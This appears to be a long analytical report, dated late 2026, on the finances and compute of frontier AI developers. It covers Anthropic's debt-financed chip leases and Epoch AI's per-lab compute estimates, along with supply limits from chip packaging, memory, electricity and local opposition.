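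Much of the increase came from counting more kinds of contract, so Anthropic did not necessarily order $700 billion of compute that autumn. But it was still signing contracts, and its commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two public filings. The last total also excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

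The timing of the payments matters more than the total. Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in its compute contracts in the twelve months after September 2026, and nearly half of the total by the end of 2030, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026). About $213.8 billion of the total is in contracts that Anthropic can still end or that depend on conditions. The company has enough cash to cover the first year's payments three times over. After that, it would owe more for compute than it earned if its revenue stopped growing, because payments through 2030 average roughly $100 billion a year and third-quarter revenue amounts to $68 billion a year. If revenue kept growing at its third-quarter pace, it would pass $100 billion a year within one quarter.

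### How lenders paid for Anthropic's Google chips

In November 2025, when its run-rate revenue was under $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how others came to provide most of the money, beginning with $34.5 billion of debt for more than one gigawatt of Google's TPU chips.

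The borrower, AI XPV Platform, is a company that exists only for this transaction. It borrows from investors led by Apollo-managed funds and uses the money to buy racks of TPUs. Anthropic leases the racks for five years, and its payments cover the interest and repay the loans. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so they never lend much before the equipment securing the debt arrives. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

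Some investors took more risk than others. The debt has three parts, called tranches, which differ in interest rate and in who gets paid first.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | before B | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | before B | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | after A1 and A2 | no |

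Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems, backs the two A tranches. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and it then pays the A investors whatever they are still owed, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. If Anthropic defaulted with the whole $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for $20 billion, the A investors would get all of that plus $10 billion from Broadcom, and the B investors would get nothing. If the racks sold for $32 billion, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B investors would recover $2 billion of their $4.5 billion.

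Epoch AI calls this vendor-supported financing, because a supplier uses its own credit to help a customer buy its products. The A2 investors accept a rate 2.75 percentage points lower than the B investors, which saves $660 million a year on $24 billion while the full amount is outstanding. The A2 investors would accept a lower rate even without Broadcom's backstop because they are repaid before the B investors, so Epoch AI treats 2.75 points as the most that the backstop could be worth.

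That limit assumes investors would have lent the full amount at no more than 8.5% without Broadcom's support. They supplied only $4.5 billion without it, and nobody knows what rate they would have wanted for six or seven times as much. If they would have wanted a higher rate, or refused to lend that much, the backstop is worth more than the comparison suggests. For Anthropic, the size of the loan probably mattered more than the rate. A saving of $660 million is about 1% of its current annual revenue, but without the racks it would have had less to sell.

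Lenders used a similar arrangement for the buildings. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to construct data centres, which Fluidstack will rent and operate for Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner in New York State, lenders still charge 7.75% interest, so they evidently see risks that Google's promise does not remove, such as construction delays.

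Suppliers also lend to Anthropic directly, on stiffer terms. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent for chips, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The 9% interest is added to the debt each quarter rather than paid in cash, so $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to $1.56 billion in five years. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue, and Amazon's money also depends on milestones. These companies sell Anthropic its computing power, lend to it and own part of it. If its sales disappointed, they could lose on all three at once and might then be slow to lend more.

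### Whether the deepest pockets win

A common argument is that the richest developer will win. The cost of staying at the frontier rises severalfold a year, so fewer and fewer companies can afford it, and the richest of those that remain will be able to buy the most compute. By this reasoning, Google is the favourite and independent companies will eventually fall behind.

Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier, but its sales grew even faster. Parekh calculates that its sales per dollar spent on compute rose from 63 cents in 2025 to $1.81 in the first half of 2026. A developer whose sales cover its rising compute costs does not need a wealthy parent company to pay them.

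If anything, rapid cost growth weakens the case for the parent companies after a few years. At its spending rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would spend about $18 billion on compute that year. Two more fourfold increases would bring that to almost $290 billion in 2028, far more than the cash Alphabet's operations generated in 2025, so even Alphabet could not cover it from advertising alone. Either costs will grow more slowly or AI revenue will have to cover them, in which case the size of the AI business matters more than the size of the parent.

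Developers can buy compute, but the price depends on when they ordered it. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on capacity under short-term contracts, which it says costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year ones. This spending was the main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Anthropic has also asked its cloud partners for more capacity than they were willing to provide, and says they increasingly see it as a competitor. Cash buys less compute for a developer that ordered too little two years ago, or whose suppliers have their own models to train.

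The recent past does not fit the argument well either. Meta had far more money than Anthropic in 2025, yet its best model was 20 months behind the frontier in February 2026. Anthropic began 2025 with run-rate revenue of $1 billion, and by August 2026 it had the best released model. But investors, including Google and Amazon, soon gave Anthropic more than $100 billion because they expected it to succeed. So a developer may need enormous sums to stay at the frontier but not need to have them at the start.

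### From revenue to compute and back

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, revenue pays for more compute, and compute produces better AI. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. If the loop is strong, a small lead should grow, because the company with the best model can buy the most compute for the next one. Whether extra compute yields a better model is a separate question, but the financial half of the loop can be tested now.

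Good models can raise revenue quickly. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, soon after Claude Opus 4.5 made its coding agents much more useful. Mowshowitz attributes the company's slower third quarter partly to models that users disliked and to the strength of GPT-6 Astra. Price also matters. OpenAI won back customers that quarter with steep price cuts as well as new models, and lower prices and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth. A developer with a better model can still earn less from it if a rival sells one nearly as good at a much lower price.

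OpenAI's recent plateau is harder to interpret. Its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target. The Wall Street Journal's sources, whom Forlini and Landymore both cite, blame much of this on the poor reception of GPT-6.2. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the model came out in mid-November and sales must have been flat for weeks before that. GPT-6.2 Astra also roughly tied for first on Epoch AI's index, so a high score evidently does not guarantee sales.

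Two flat months are weak evidence that OpenAI has stopped growing, because its revenue growth was already uneven, at 18% in the second quarter and almost 50% in the third. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, but four quarters at 47% would still multiply its revenue more than fourfold. You and Bye leave open how long growth at this pace can last. If frontier AI revenue tripled every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years, so they expect that either growth will slow before then or AI will have dramatically changed the economy.

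The bigger weakness in the loop is that leads are much shorter than compute contracts. The median lead on Epoch AI's index has lasted about seven weeks, while Anthropic's TPU lease lasts five years. Lenders and suppliers therefore care little about who is ahead this month and more about whether a developer will still have customers in 2030. A short lead helps only if it changes that expectation, and a developer that signs contracts based on rapid growth still has to pay if the growth stops.

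### Whether capital itself is the bottleneck

Epoch AI concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Lenders put up nearly $50 billion for a project that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was a fraction of that, and its revenue has since grown several times over. The sponsored article on The Information argues instead that capital is scarcer than compute. It cites an estimate by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection that implies nearly $7 trillion of investment by 2030.

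The article's speakers were executives of Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which borrow heavily to buy chips and would gain if lenders were less cautious. Their remarks do not support the headline well. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave thought markets would always finance contracts with creditworthy customers. Charles Fisher, Lambda's finance chief, said the difficulty could be less about capital than about "choreography", since customers want capacity sooner than anyone can build it.

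Capital seems plentiful for developers that lenders and investors expect to grow, and much scarcer for others. In the same few weeks of late 2026, Anthropic raised $81 billion without difficulty while OpenAI struggled to find $20 billion. OpenAI still has enough cash for its next model, but a long plateau could limit what it orders for 2028 or 2029.

Epoch AI's case also depends heavily on guarantees. Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the $34.5 billion, and it hopes to work with Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way by 2028, for OpenAI and others as well as Anthropic. At about the same cost per gigawatt, that would take nearly $700 billion of debt. If suppliers had to guarantee the same share, they would be covering about $600 billion. Broadcom is unlikely to be able to guarantee that much alone, so lenders would have to find other guarantors or accept much more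 of the risk that the developers default.

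## Compute: how much each developer uses

A compute contract signed in 2026 may not deliver any chips until 2028 or later, so a developer's commitments are a poor guide to what its researchers can use today. Ownership is also a poor guide, because OpenAI owned almost no compute at the end of 2025 but probably had more available than any other frontier laboratory. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at that time, according to Epoch AI's *hyperscalers control most compute*.

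### Owned, running and available

An AI developer can have far less compute available than its parent company owns. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned chips equal to about 5.0 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Only about 3.4 million of these were running, because new chips can take up to half a year to install. Google's cloud business and other products used just over half of the running capacity, leaving Google DeepMind with about 1.6 million, less than a third of what Google owned.

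The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the five American laboratories, in millions of H100e. The estimates cover all operational chips a laboratory can use for research, training and serving customers, including chips idle for part of the day.

| Developer | December 2024 | December 2025 | 90% interval for December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
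| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| xAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI has the highest central estimate, but its whole interval fits inside Google DeepMind's. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, there is only about a 60% chance that OpenAI had more compute. OpenAI is much more likely to have been ahead of Anthropic, which had also raised less money.

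### How Epoch AI makes the estimates

Epoch AI estimates each laboratory's compute from what the company has disclosed, and sets a range for every quantity it has to guess. It then repeatedly draws random values from those ranges and calculates a result each time. It reports the median result as its estimate, with an interval that contains 90% of the results.

OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates how many chips that could power by assuming that OpenAI's fleet had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales. As a check on the estimate, 1.9 gigawatts divided by 1.74 million H100e is about 1.1 kilowatts each. An H100 draws about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, while the more efficient GB200 uses 0.83 kilowatts per H100e. A fleet with two-fifths of its capacity in H100s and the rest in GB200s would average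 1.1 kilowatts. That mix is plausible for a company that tripled its power during the year Nvidia's customers moved to the newer chips.

Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from its reported $16.3 billion cloud bill and got 1.64 million H100e, only 6% lower. The main uncertainty is whether the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other building equipment. Epoch AI gives that a 10% chance, and it would mean OpenAI had just over a million H100e.

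The figure for Anthropic depends on a competitor's estimate. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. The memo promoted OpenAI's advantage in compute, according to the headline of taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Any bias would therefore probably make Anthropic look smaller than it was. About half of Anthropic's power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide roughly a quarter less computing per megawatt than its other chips. Averaged across all its chips, a megawatt provides about 865 H100e, which gives the total of 1.19 million.

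Anthropic's reported cloud bill suggests that it had less compute than estimated. It paid $6.8 billion in 2025, 42% of what OpenAI paid, but supposedly had 74% as much compute. Cheaper chips could explain some of the difference, as could growth late in the year, which would raise the December figure more than the annual bill. Epoch AI also estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana held 470,000 H100e for Anthropic, which rented many more chips elsewhere. The true total is therefore unlikely to be far below the interval.

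The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders know roughly how many chips the parent companies own but not who inside uses them. Half of Google's compute serves its cloud business, and some of that half counts towards DeepMind because it runs Gemini for business customers. Epoch AI's central guess is that DeepMind had 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall, but it considers any overall share from 32% to 67% plausible. A better count of Google's chips would hardly narrow the range for DeepMind, because even if Google had exactly 3.4 million H100e running, DeepMind could have had anywhere between 1.1 and 2.3 million of them.

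Epoch AI estimates that Meta had about 1.7 million H100e running and that its laboratory used between 33% and 81% of them. It bases that range on remarks by Meta's executives and outside analysts, and calls it "vibe-sy". xAI's range is narrow because SpaceX has disclosed how many chips are in the Memphis data centres, and xAI was their only user in 2025. The main uncertainty is whether part of Colossus 2 began running just before or just after New Year. Epoch AI's documentation gives 635,000 for xAI, slightly more than the table does.

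Epoch AI excludes the chips that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models to Microsoft's own customers, which could add as much as 25% to OpenAI's total. It includes the equivalent chips for Anthropic, about a tenth of Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for them. Neither developer could easily switch such chips to research, so it makes sense to leave them out when predicting who will build the best model.

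### Growth in 2026

No comparable estimate exists for late 2026, but spending gives a rough idea of compute use. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If the fourth quarter costs another $10 billion, the 2026 total will be about $29 billion, 67 times the 2023 figure, which is roughly fourfold growth each year.

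OpenAI's compute spending has roughly tripled each year. In testimony, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put its compute spending for 2026 at $50 billion. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending kept growing at their current rates, Anthropic would need about two more years to match OpenAI's annual spending.

Anthropic seems to have grown faster than it planned. In April, Kim (2026) reported in *the great compute crunch* that OpenAI and Anthropic together expected to spend nearly $65 billion during the year. If OpenAI's share was $50 billion, Anthropic expected to spend about $15 billion, but it had already spent almost $19 billion by the end of September.

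Spending four times as much does not necessarily buy four times the computing power. About half of Anthropic's third-quarter spending went on the expensive short-term capacity that Rijo described, so it got less for its money. But AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year.

Forecasts of electrical power, unlike spending figures, don't depend on price. In May 2026 Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. If all of OpenAI's new servers were as efficient as the GB200, it would then have 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e. Under these forecasts, Anthropic would have caught up with OpenAI in power, but perhaps not in computing capacity, because the two companies use different chips. The spending figures suggest that OpenAI is still ahead.

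SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in Memphis by mid-2026, more than twice what xAI used at the end of 2025. But it had rented out Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100e, and Google was due to start renting about the same amount in October. That would leave xAI with around 0.8 million, not counting new chips or further rentals. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1.8 million by early 2027, but xAI's share will depend on how much SpaceX rents to others.

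### Compute for research and compute for customers

A developer with more compute overall can still have less for research if it serves more customers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains why the research part matters. Researchers can't tell whether an idea works until they have tested it, which takes R&D compute, and the compute is wasted if nobody has good ideas to test. He uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

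software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Under the formula, doubling R&D compute with the same staff makes progress an estimated 37% faster. The formula excludes chips that serve customers, although the revenue they bring in can pay for more research. Its exponents are one modeller's judgement, so its results are only rough.

OpenAI used most of its compute for research in 2024. By 2025, when it had far more users to serve, it used only about half for research, or roughly 870,000 H100e at the end of the year. Anthropic spent more than half of its compute spending on research that year. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Lennart Heim, a policy expert who co-founded Epoch AI, mentioned reports that such companies use about 60% of their compute for research. At 60%, Anthropic would have had about 710,000 H100e for research.

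On these figures, OpenAI had 46% more compute than Anthropic but only about 22% more for research. By Greenblatt's formula, the extra 22% would make progress about 9% faster. Anthropic could have matched OpenAI's research compute by giving research 73% of its chips. Epoch AI found weak evidence in Alphabet's accounts that Google DeepMind used around a million H100e for research, and considers it quite plausible that this was more than OpenAI used.

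Anthropic may have overtaken OpenAI in research compute by the third quarter of 2026, but the difference is too small to say which was ahead. Serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of the year. If two-thirds of its third-quarter bill went to research, that was about $6.7 billion. OpenAI's planned $50 billion for the year averages $12.5 billion a quarter, or $6.25 billion for research if half went there. But OpenAI's spending was probably rising through the year, the share going to research may have changed, and the two companies pay different prices for compute.

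Anthropic published an estimate that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, and AI-driven research and development about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Because these are shares of research compute, they do not show how much compute went to customers. They also cover only one week and are Anthropic's own measurements.

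Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose, and let an independent auditor check the result. Sorting the jobs would take some judgement. When a company's own coding agents help its researchers, the computation is inference but the purpose is research. A conversation with a customer can later become training data. A company could also count idle chips, such as spares or new installations, in either category unless they had their own.

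### The shortage of spring 2026

In late March 2026, some heavy users of Claude reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that they would use up their allowance faster at busy times, and it stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI had more compute but was also reallocating it. It began shutting down Sora, its video generator, while the number of developers using Codex, its coding assistant, rose to four million a week.

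Heim told Scientific American that flat-rate subscriptions work badly for AI. A heavy user of an ordinary internet service costs little more to serve than a light one, but someone who uses an AI model ten times as much costs about ten times as much. If ten times as many people each use a model ten times as heavily, the developer needs close to a hundred times the compute, and data centres cannot grow that fast. Heim thought developers preferred limiting usage to raising prices, so that everyone could still use the models.

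Anthropic had also been more cautious about buying capacity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that it was spending "somewhat less than some of the other players", which taekim cites as evidence that Anthropic underestimated demand. Investors had liked this caution. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic had shown discipline while OpenAI's heavy spending was reducing demand for OpenAI's shares. Two weeks later, OpenAI was telling investors that its compute gave it an advantage over Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026).

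Anthropic could hardly have been expected to predict that its revenue run rate would triple in one quarter, and a developer that builds for such growth and does not get it must pay for idle chips. But the shortage also resulted from how Anthropic divided the compute it had. Customers hit their usage limits during the same half-year in which most of its compute spending went to research. Moving chips to customers would have been awkward because customer demand peaks in the daytime, while training runs around the clock. Still, with so large a share going to research, Anthropic could probably have served more people. It seems to have prioritized its next models over some immediate sales.

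The compute shortage affected the whole market. In May, Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% since the start of 2026, and thought Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause. In June, Bogaart and colleagues described research by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that found demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

Supply was also growing quickly, and H100-equivalents (H100e) understate that growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A developer that doubles its fleet in H100e may therefore be able to serve considerably more than twice as many agents, if the added chips are new.

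In May, Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1 from SpaceX, which was the fastest way to ease its compute shortage. The deal covered more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts that Anthropic could use within a month. *Anthropic's growth is outrunning its compute* reported that the company then doubled the five-hour usage limits for its coding tool, Claude Code, and ended the peak-time reductions in those limits for individual subscribers. In April it had promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts, but most of that capacity would take years to arrive.

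### Renting from a competitor

SpaceX helped Google, a competitor of its own laboratory, serve more customers, and got a very good price for doing so. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, or about $11.50 per chip per hour. In August 2025, a GB200 on a three-year contract cost about $3.30 an hour. If Google is renting chips of that generation, it is paying more than three times as much. The spring price rise explains only a small part of the difference. Google presumably paid the rest to get a large number of chips quickly.

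Anthropic probably paid a premium too. Its original payment of $1.25 billion a month would be about $6 per H100e-hour if it covered only Colossus 1, but it also covered an undisclosed part of Colossus 2, so the true price was lower. Anthropic and SpaceX then signed more deals, which by October allowed Anthropic to buy up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, according to Forlini.

Renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic leaves xAI with fewer chips. The site was about a fifth of SpaceX's Memphis fleet in mid-2026. The deal makes sense if xAI could not have earned as much with those chips, and SpaceX can use the rent to buy newer ones. It makes less sense if the extra capacity helps Anthropic win customers who might have chosen Grok. Google faces the same choice when it rents Anthropic TPUs that DeepMind could use, but it also owns part of Anthropic, so it gains if Anthropic does well. Google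 also rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX.

A compute provider's power over a developer that rents from it depends heavily on the contract. SpaceX can end the May agreement, under which Anthropic rents Colossus 1, with 90 days' notice. Epoch AI's figures suggest that Anthropic had at least 1.7 million H100e by mid-2026, counting its stock at the end of 2025, Colossus 1 and the growth of the Indiana campus. Colossus 1 was therefore at most about a sixth of its compute. With a third of its compute serving customers, Anthropic could lose up to half of its serving capacity if it lost Colossus 1 and refused to cut research. The usage limits of the spring would then probably return.

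Such a move would cost SpaceX more than a billion dollars a month until it found another tenant. It might find one quickly in a tight market, so the threat is most credible when compute is scarce, which is also when carrying it out would hurt Anthropic most. Colossus 1 matters less as Anthropic's fleet grows, and its 300 megawatts would be only 6% of a 5-gigawatt fleet.

Google has less need to make threats because it can give DeepMind the next batch of TPUs. Anthropic's cloud partners have already declined some of its requests for more capacity.

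Anthropic has committed to $125.2 billion in rent, before interest, under five-year leases for its plan to set up its own data centres. Forlini reports that Anthropic calls the plan Anthropic Direct. The data centres will give it more control over buildings and electricity, but it will still depend on Google because many of the racks it is leasing contain Google's TPUs. Anthropic can move some work to Amazon's, Nvidia's or AMD's chips, but only if it can get enough of them.

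## What limits further scaling, and for whom

A developer gets more compute when factories make more chips or when it takes a larger share of the supply. OpenAI and Anthropic have gained compute in both ways, but their share can keep growing only until they hold most of the supply.

Chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but some were not yet installed. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100 equivalents were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The five American laboratories together used about 6.1 million, which is 38% of the higher figure and 51% of the lower. Epoch AI concludes that they probably used less than half. Much of the rest probably ran smaller developers' models, open-weight models, recommender systems and software for fields such as biology and robotics.

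### How long the headroom lasts

Epoch AI uses "headroom" for the compute that the leading developers do not yet use. While it lasts, they can grow faster than the world's supply. Suppose two companies start with 20% of supply and quadruple their compute every year, while supply triples. Their share grows by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

It reaches 40% after about 2.4 years and 80% after about 4.8. It would reach 100% after 5.6 years, so the companies have to slow down before then.

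The starting share is realistic, because OpenAI and Anthropic together used roughly 15–20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. But supply has grown more slowly than in the example. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing about 2.5-fold a year, the total stock will soon grow at that rate too, and the headroom will run out much earlier.

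| Years from the start | Share if supply triples yearly | Share if supply grows 2.5-fold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | impossible |
| 5 | 84% | impossible |

Once the headroom is gone, the leading developers as a group can grow only as fast as supply. To keep quadrupling, they would need the whole industry to quadruple its output each year. Even if chips keep becoming about 30% more cost-effective annually, spending would have to roughly triple every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to reach about $9.5 trillion in 2029, or around 9% of current world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI itself greatly speeds up the economy.

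Progress would continue after that point. Even with flat spending, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, and developers could still train new models on the compute they had. But a leading developer could then grow faster than the industry only at the expense of the others.

The headroom may also be harder to use than the example implies. Other customers hold much of that compute under long contracts, so a developer has to wait for the contracts to expire or pay someone to give up their chips, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1.

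### Chip factories

An AI chip requires three scarce inputs. The logic die does the arithmetic, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the data, and advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips and does most of the packaging.

Packaging was the tightest of the three in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC eased the shortage within about a year by nearly doubling its packaging capacity, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. (A wafer is a silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once.)

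Advanced logic was less of a constraint than packaging and high-bandwidth memory because AI chips used a much smaller share of the supply. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used more than 90% of the packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025 but only about 12% of the advanced logic. Makers of phones and PCs bought much of the rest, and AI companies could get more by outbidding them. This room for growth could also run out quickly. If AI chips needed twice as many wafers each year and total output stayed flat, their share would rise from 12% to 96% in three years.

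TSMC is expanding, so the limit is further off than that. It is building nearly 20 factories and plans to spend $60–64 billion in 2026 (张, *台积电法说会*). New factories for its 3-nanometre process, which Nvidia's next chips will use, should start production in Taiwan in early 2027, in Arizona later that year, and at two more sites in 2028. Until then, supply will probably stay short. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in June that demand had "outstripped what we can supply" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In October the company expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*).

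The shortage affects every American developer because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. It hurts most when a developer needs more chips than its supplier ordered. A factory makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and building a new factory takes years.

### High-bandwidth memory

A chip spends much of its time fetching a model's parameters from memory, so faster arithmetic helps little without more memory. Each generation therefore carries more high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of what designers paid for a chip's components.

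Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix warned in October 2026 that the memory shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Long-term agreements already cover more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. *RAMageddon is ready to rage on through 2030* (Schoon, 2026) went further and reported that the company had sold out through 2029.

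Memory makers gain when customers believe they must order now, so their profits are better evidence of a shortage than their forecasts are. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion in the third quarter, a margin of 80%. Companies can rarely charge that much more than their costs unless buyers have no good alternative.

High margins also encourage memory makers to expand production, which is how earlier memory shortages ended. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) described investors' fears of oversupply, and by late October SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-2026 peak. The shortage seems certain to last into 2027, but a forecast for 2030 depends on how much AI companies will spend by then, which nobody knows.

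Memory makers sell mainly to chip designers, so a laboratory's supply depends on how well its chip designer planned. For OpenAI, that designer is mostly Nvidia. Anthropic uses four makes of chip, which protects it if one is late but not if there is a general memory shortage, because all four need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese developers are worse off because American export controls have cut most of them off from HBM.

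### Electricity and construction

Delivering electricity to data centres is a bigger constraint than generating it. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argues that America has enough electricity for its data centres but cannot get it to them. Before a large site can draw power, the utility has to study whether its lines and transformers can carry the load, and then build whatever is missing. This can take years. Rob Gramlich, who runs the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Fortune that utilities "got out of practice" during about 25 years of almost flat demand.

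*A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports a calculation by the insurance broker Howden that power to American data centres has grown 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown 2%. Data centres took only about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, so 19% growth in their demand would use about one percentage point of capacity a year, half of what the grid adds. But demand is now growing much faster than 19%. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecasts a rise from 31 gigawatts in 2025 to 66 in 2027, or about 46% a year.

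Analysts disagree about how many projects are late. Goldman Sachs expects 50–60% of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years to open on time. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, puts the historical figure at about 72% for sites due within a year. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30–50% of projects due in 2026 would be delayed.

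SemiAnalysis, a chip and data-centre research firm, disputes Sightline's data. Sightline counted about 5 gigawatts under construction out of the 12 due in 2026. SemiAnalysis checked satellite images and found more than 5 gigawatts at the sites of the two largest cloud companies alone. If SemiAnalysis is right, Sightline's estimate of delays is too high, but that would not affect Goldman's.

The research firm IIR Energy expected about 37 gigawatts of data center capacity to open in 2027, but by 4 August 2026 builders had not begun to clear the land for about 20 of those gigawatts, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying*. A typical project opens 18 months after clearing begins, so one that started the next day would open in February 2028. SynMax, another data firm, expects 2027 completions in the low 20s of gigawatts.

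After allowing for cooling, 20 gigawatts of GB200 servers would still provide about as many H100 equivalents as the world had bought by the end of 2025. Many of the new sites will do other work, but the delays seem more likely to slow growth than stop it.

That limit may affect OpenAI more than most developers, because its plans are so large. It expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, and if it ends 2026 with 5 or 6 as outside forecasters expect, it will need to add 6 or 7 in a single year. That is roughly 30% of all the capacity SynMax expects to open in the United States. Tom's Hardware reported satellite evidence of possible delays at 40% of AI data-centre sites, including OpenAI's, though the companies denied that they were behind schedule. It also reported a shortage of electricians and pipe fitters.

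Large builders can avoid some of the wait. The biggest AI sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Many cloud companies now plan to generate their own power, and Google has bought the energy company Intersect Power. TSMC sent staff to check American sites and told investors in October that the cloud companies were well prepared. TSMC has an interest in sounding confident, but it is also risking its own money, since it would lose heavily if it built factories for chips that customers didn't have the power to run.

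### Local opposition

On 3 November 2026, American voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. A survey that summer by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center had found that 61% of adults, and 70% of those under 30, opposed new data centres in their area.

Their complaints about bills have some basis. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated that data centres raised wholesale electricity prices in 2025 by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and by almost 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth. Wholesale power makes up 30–50% of a household bill, so the whole bill would rise by at most about 10%. But Feng and You also found that, across four grids, data centres paid only 38% of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused.

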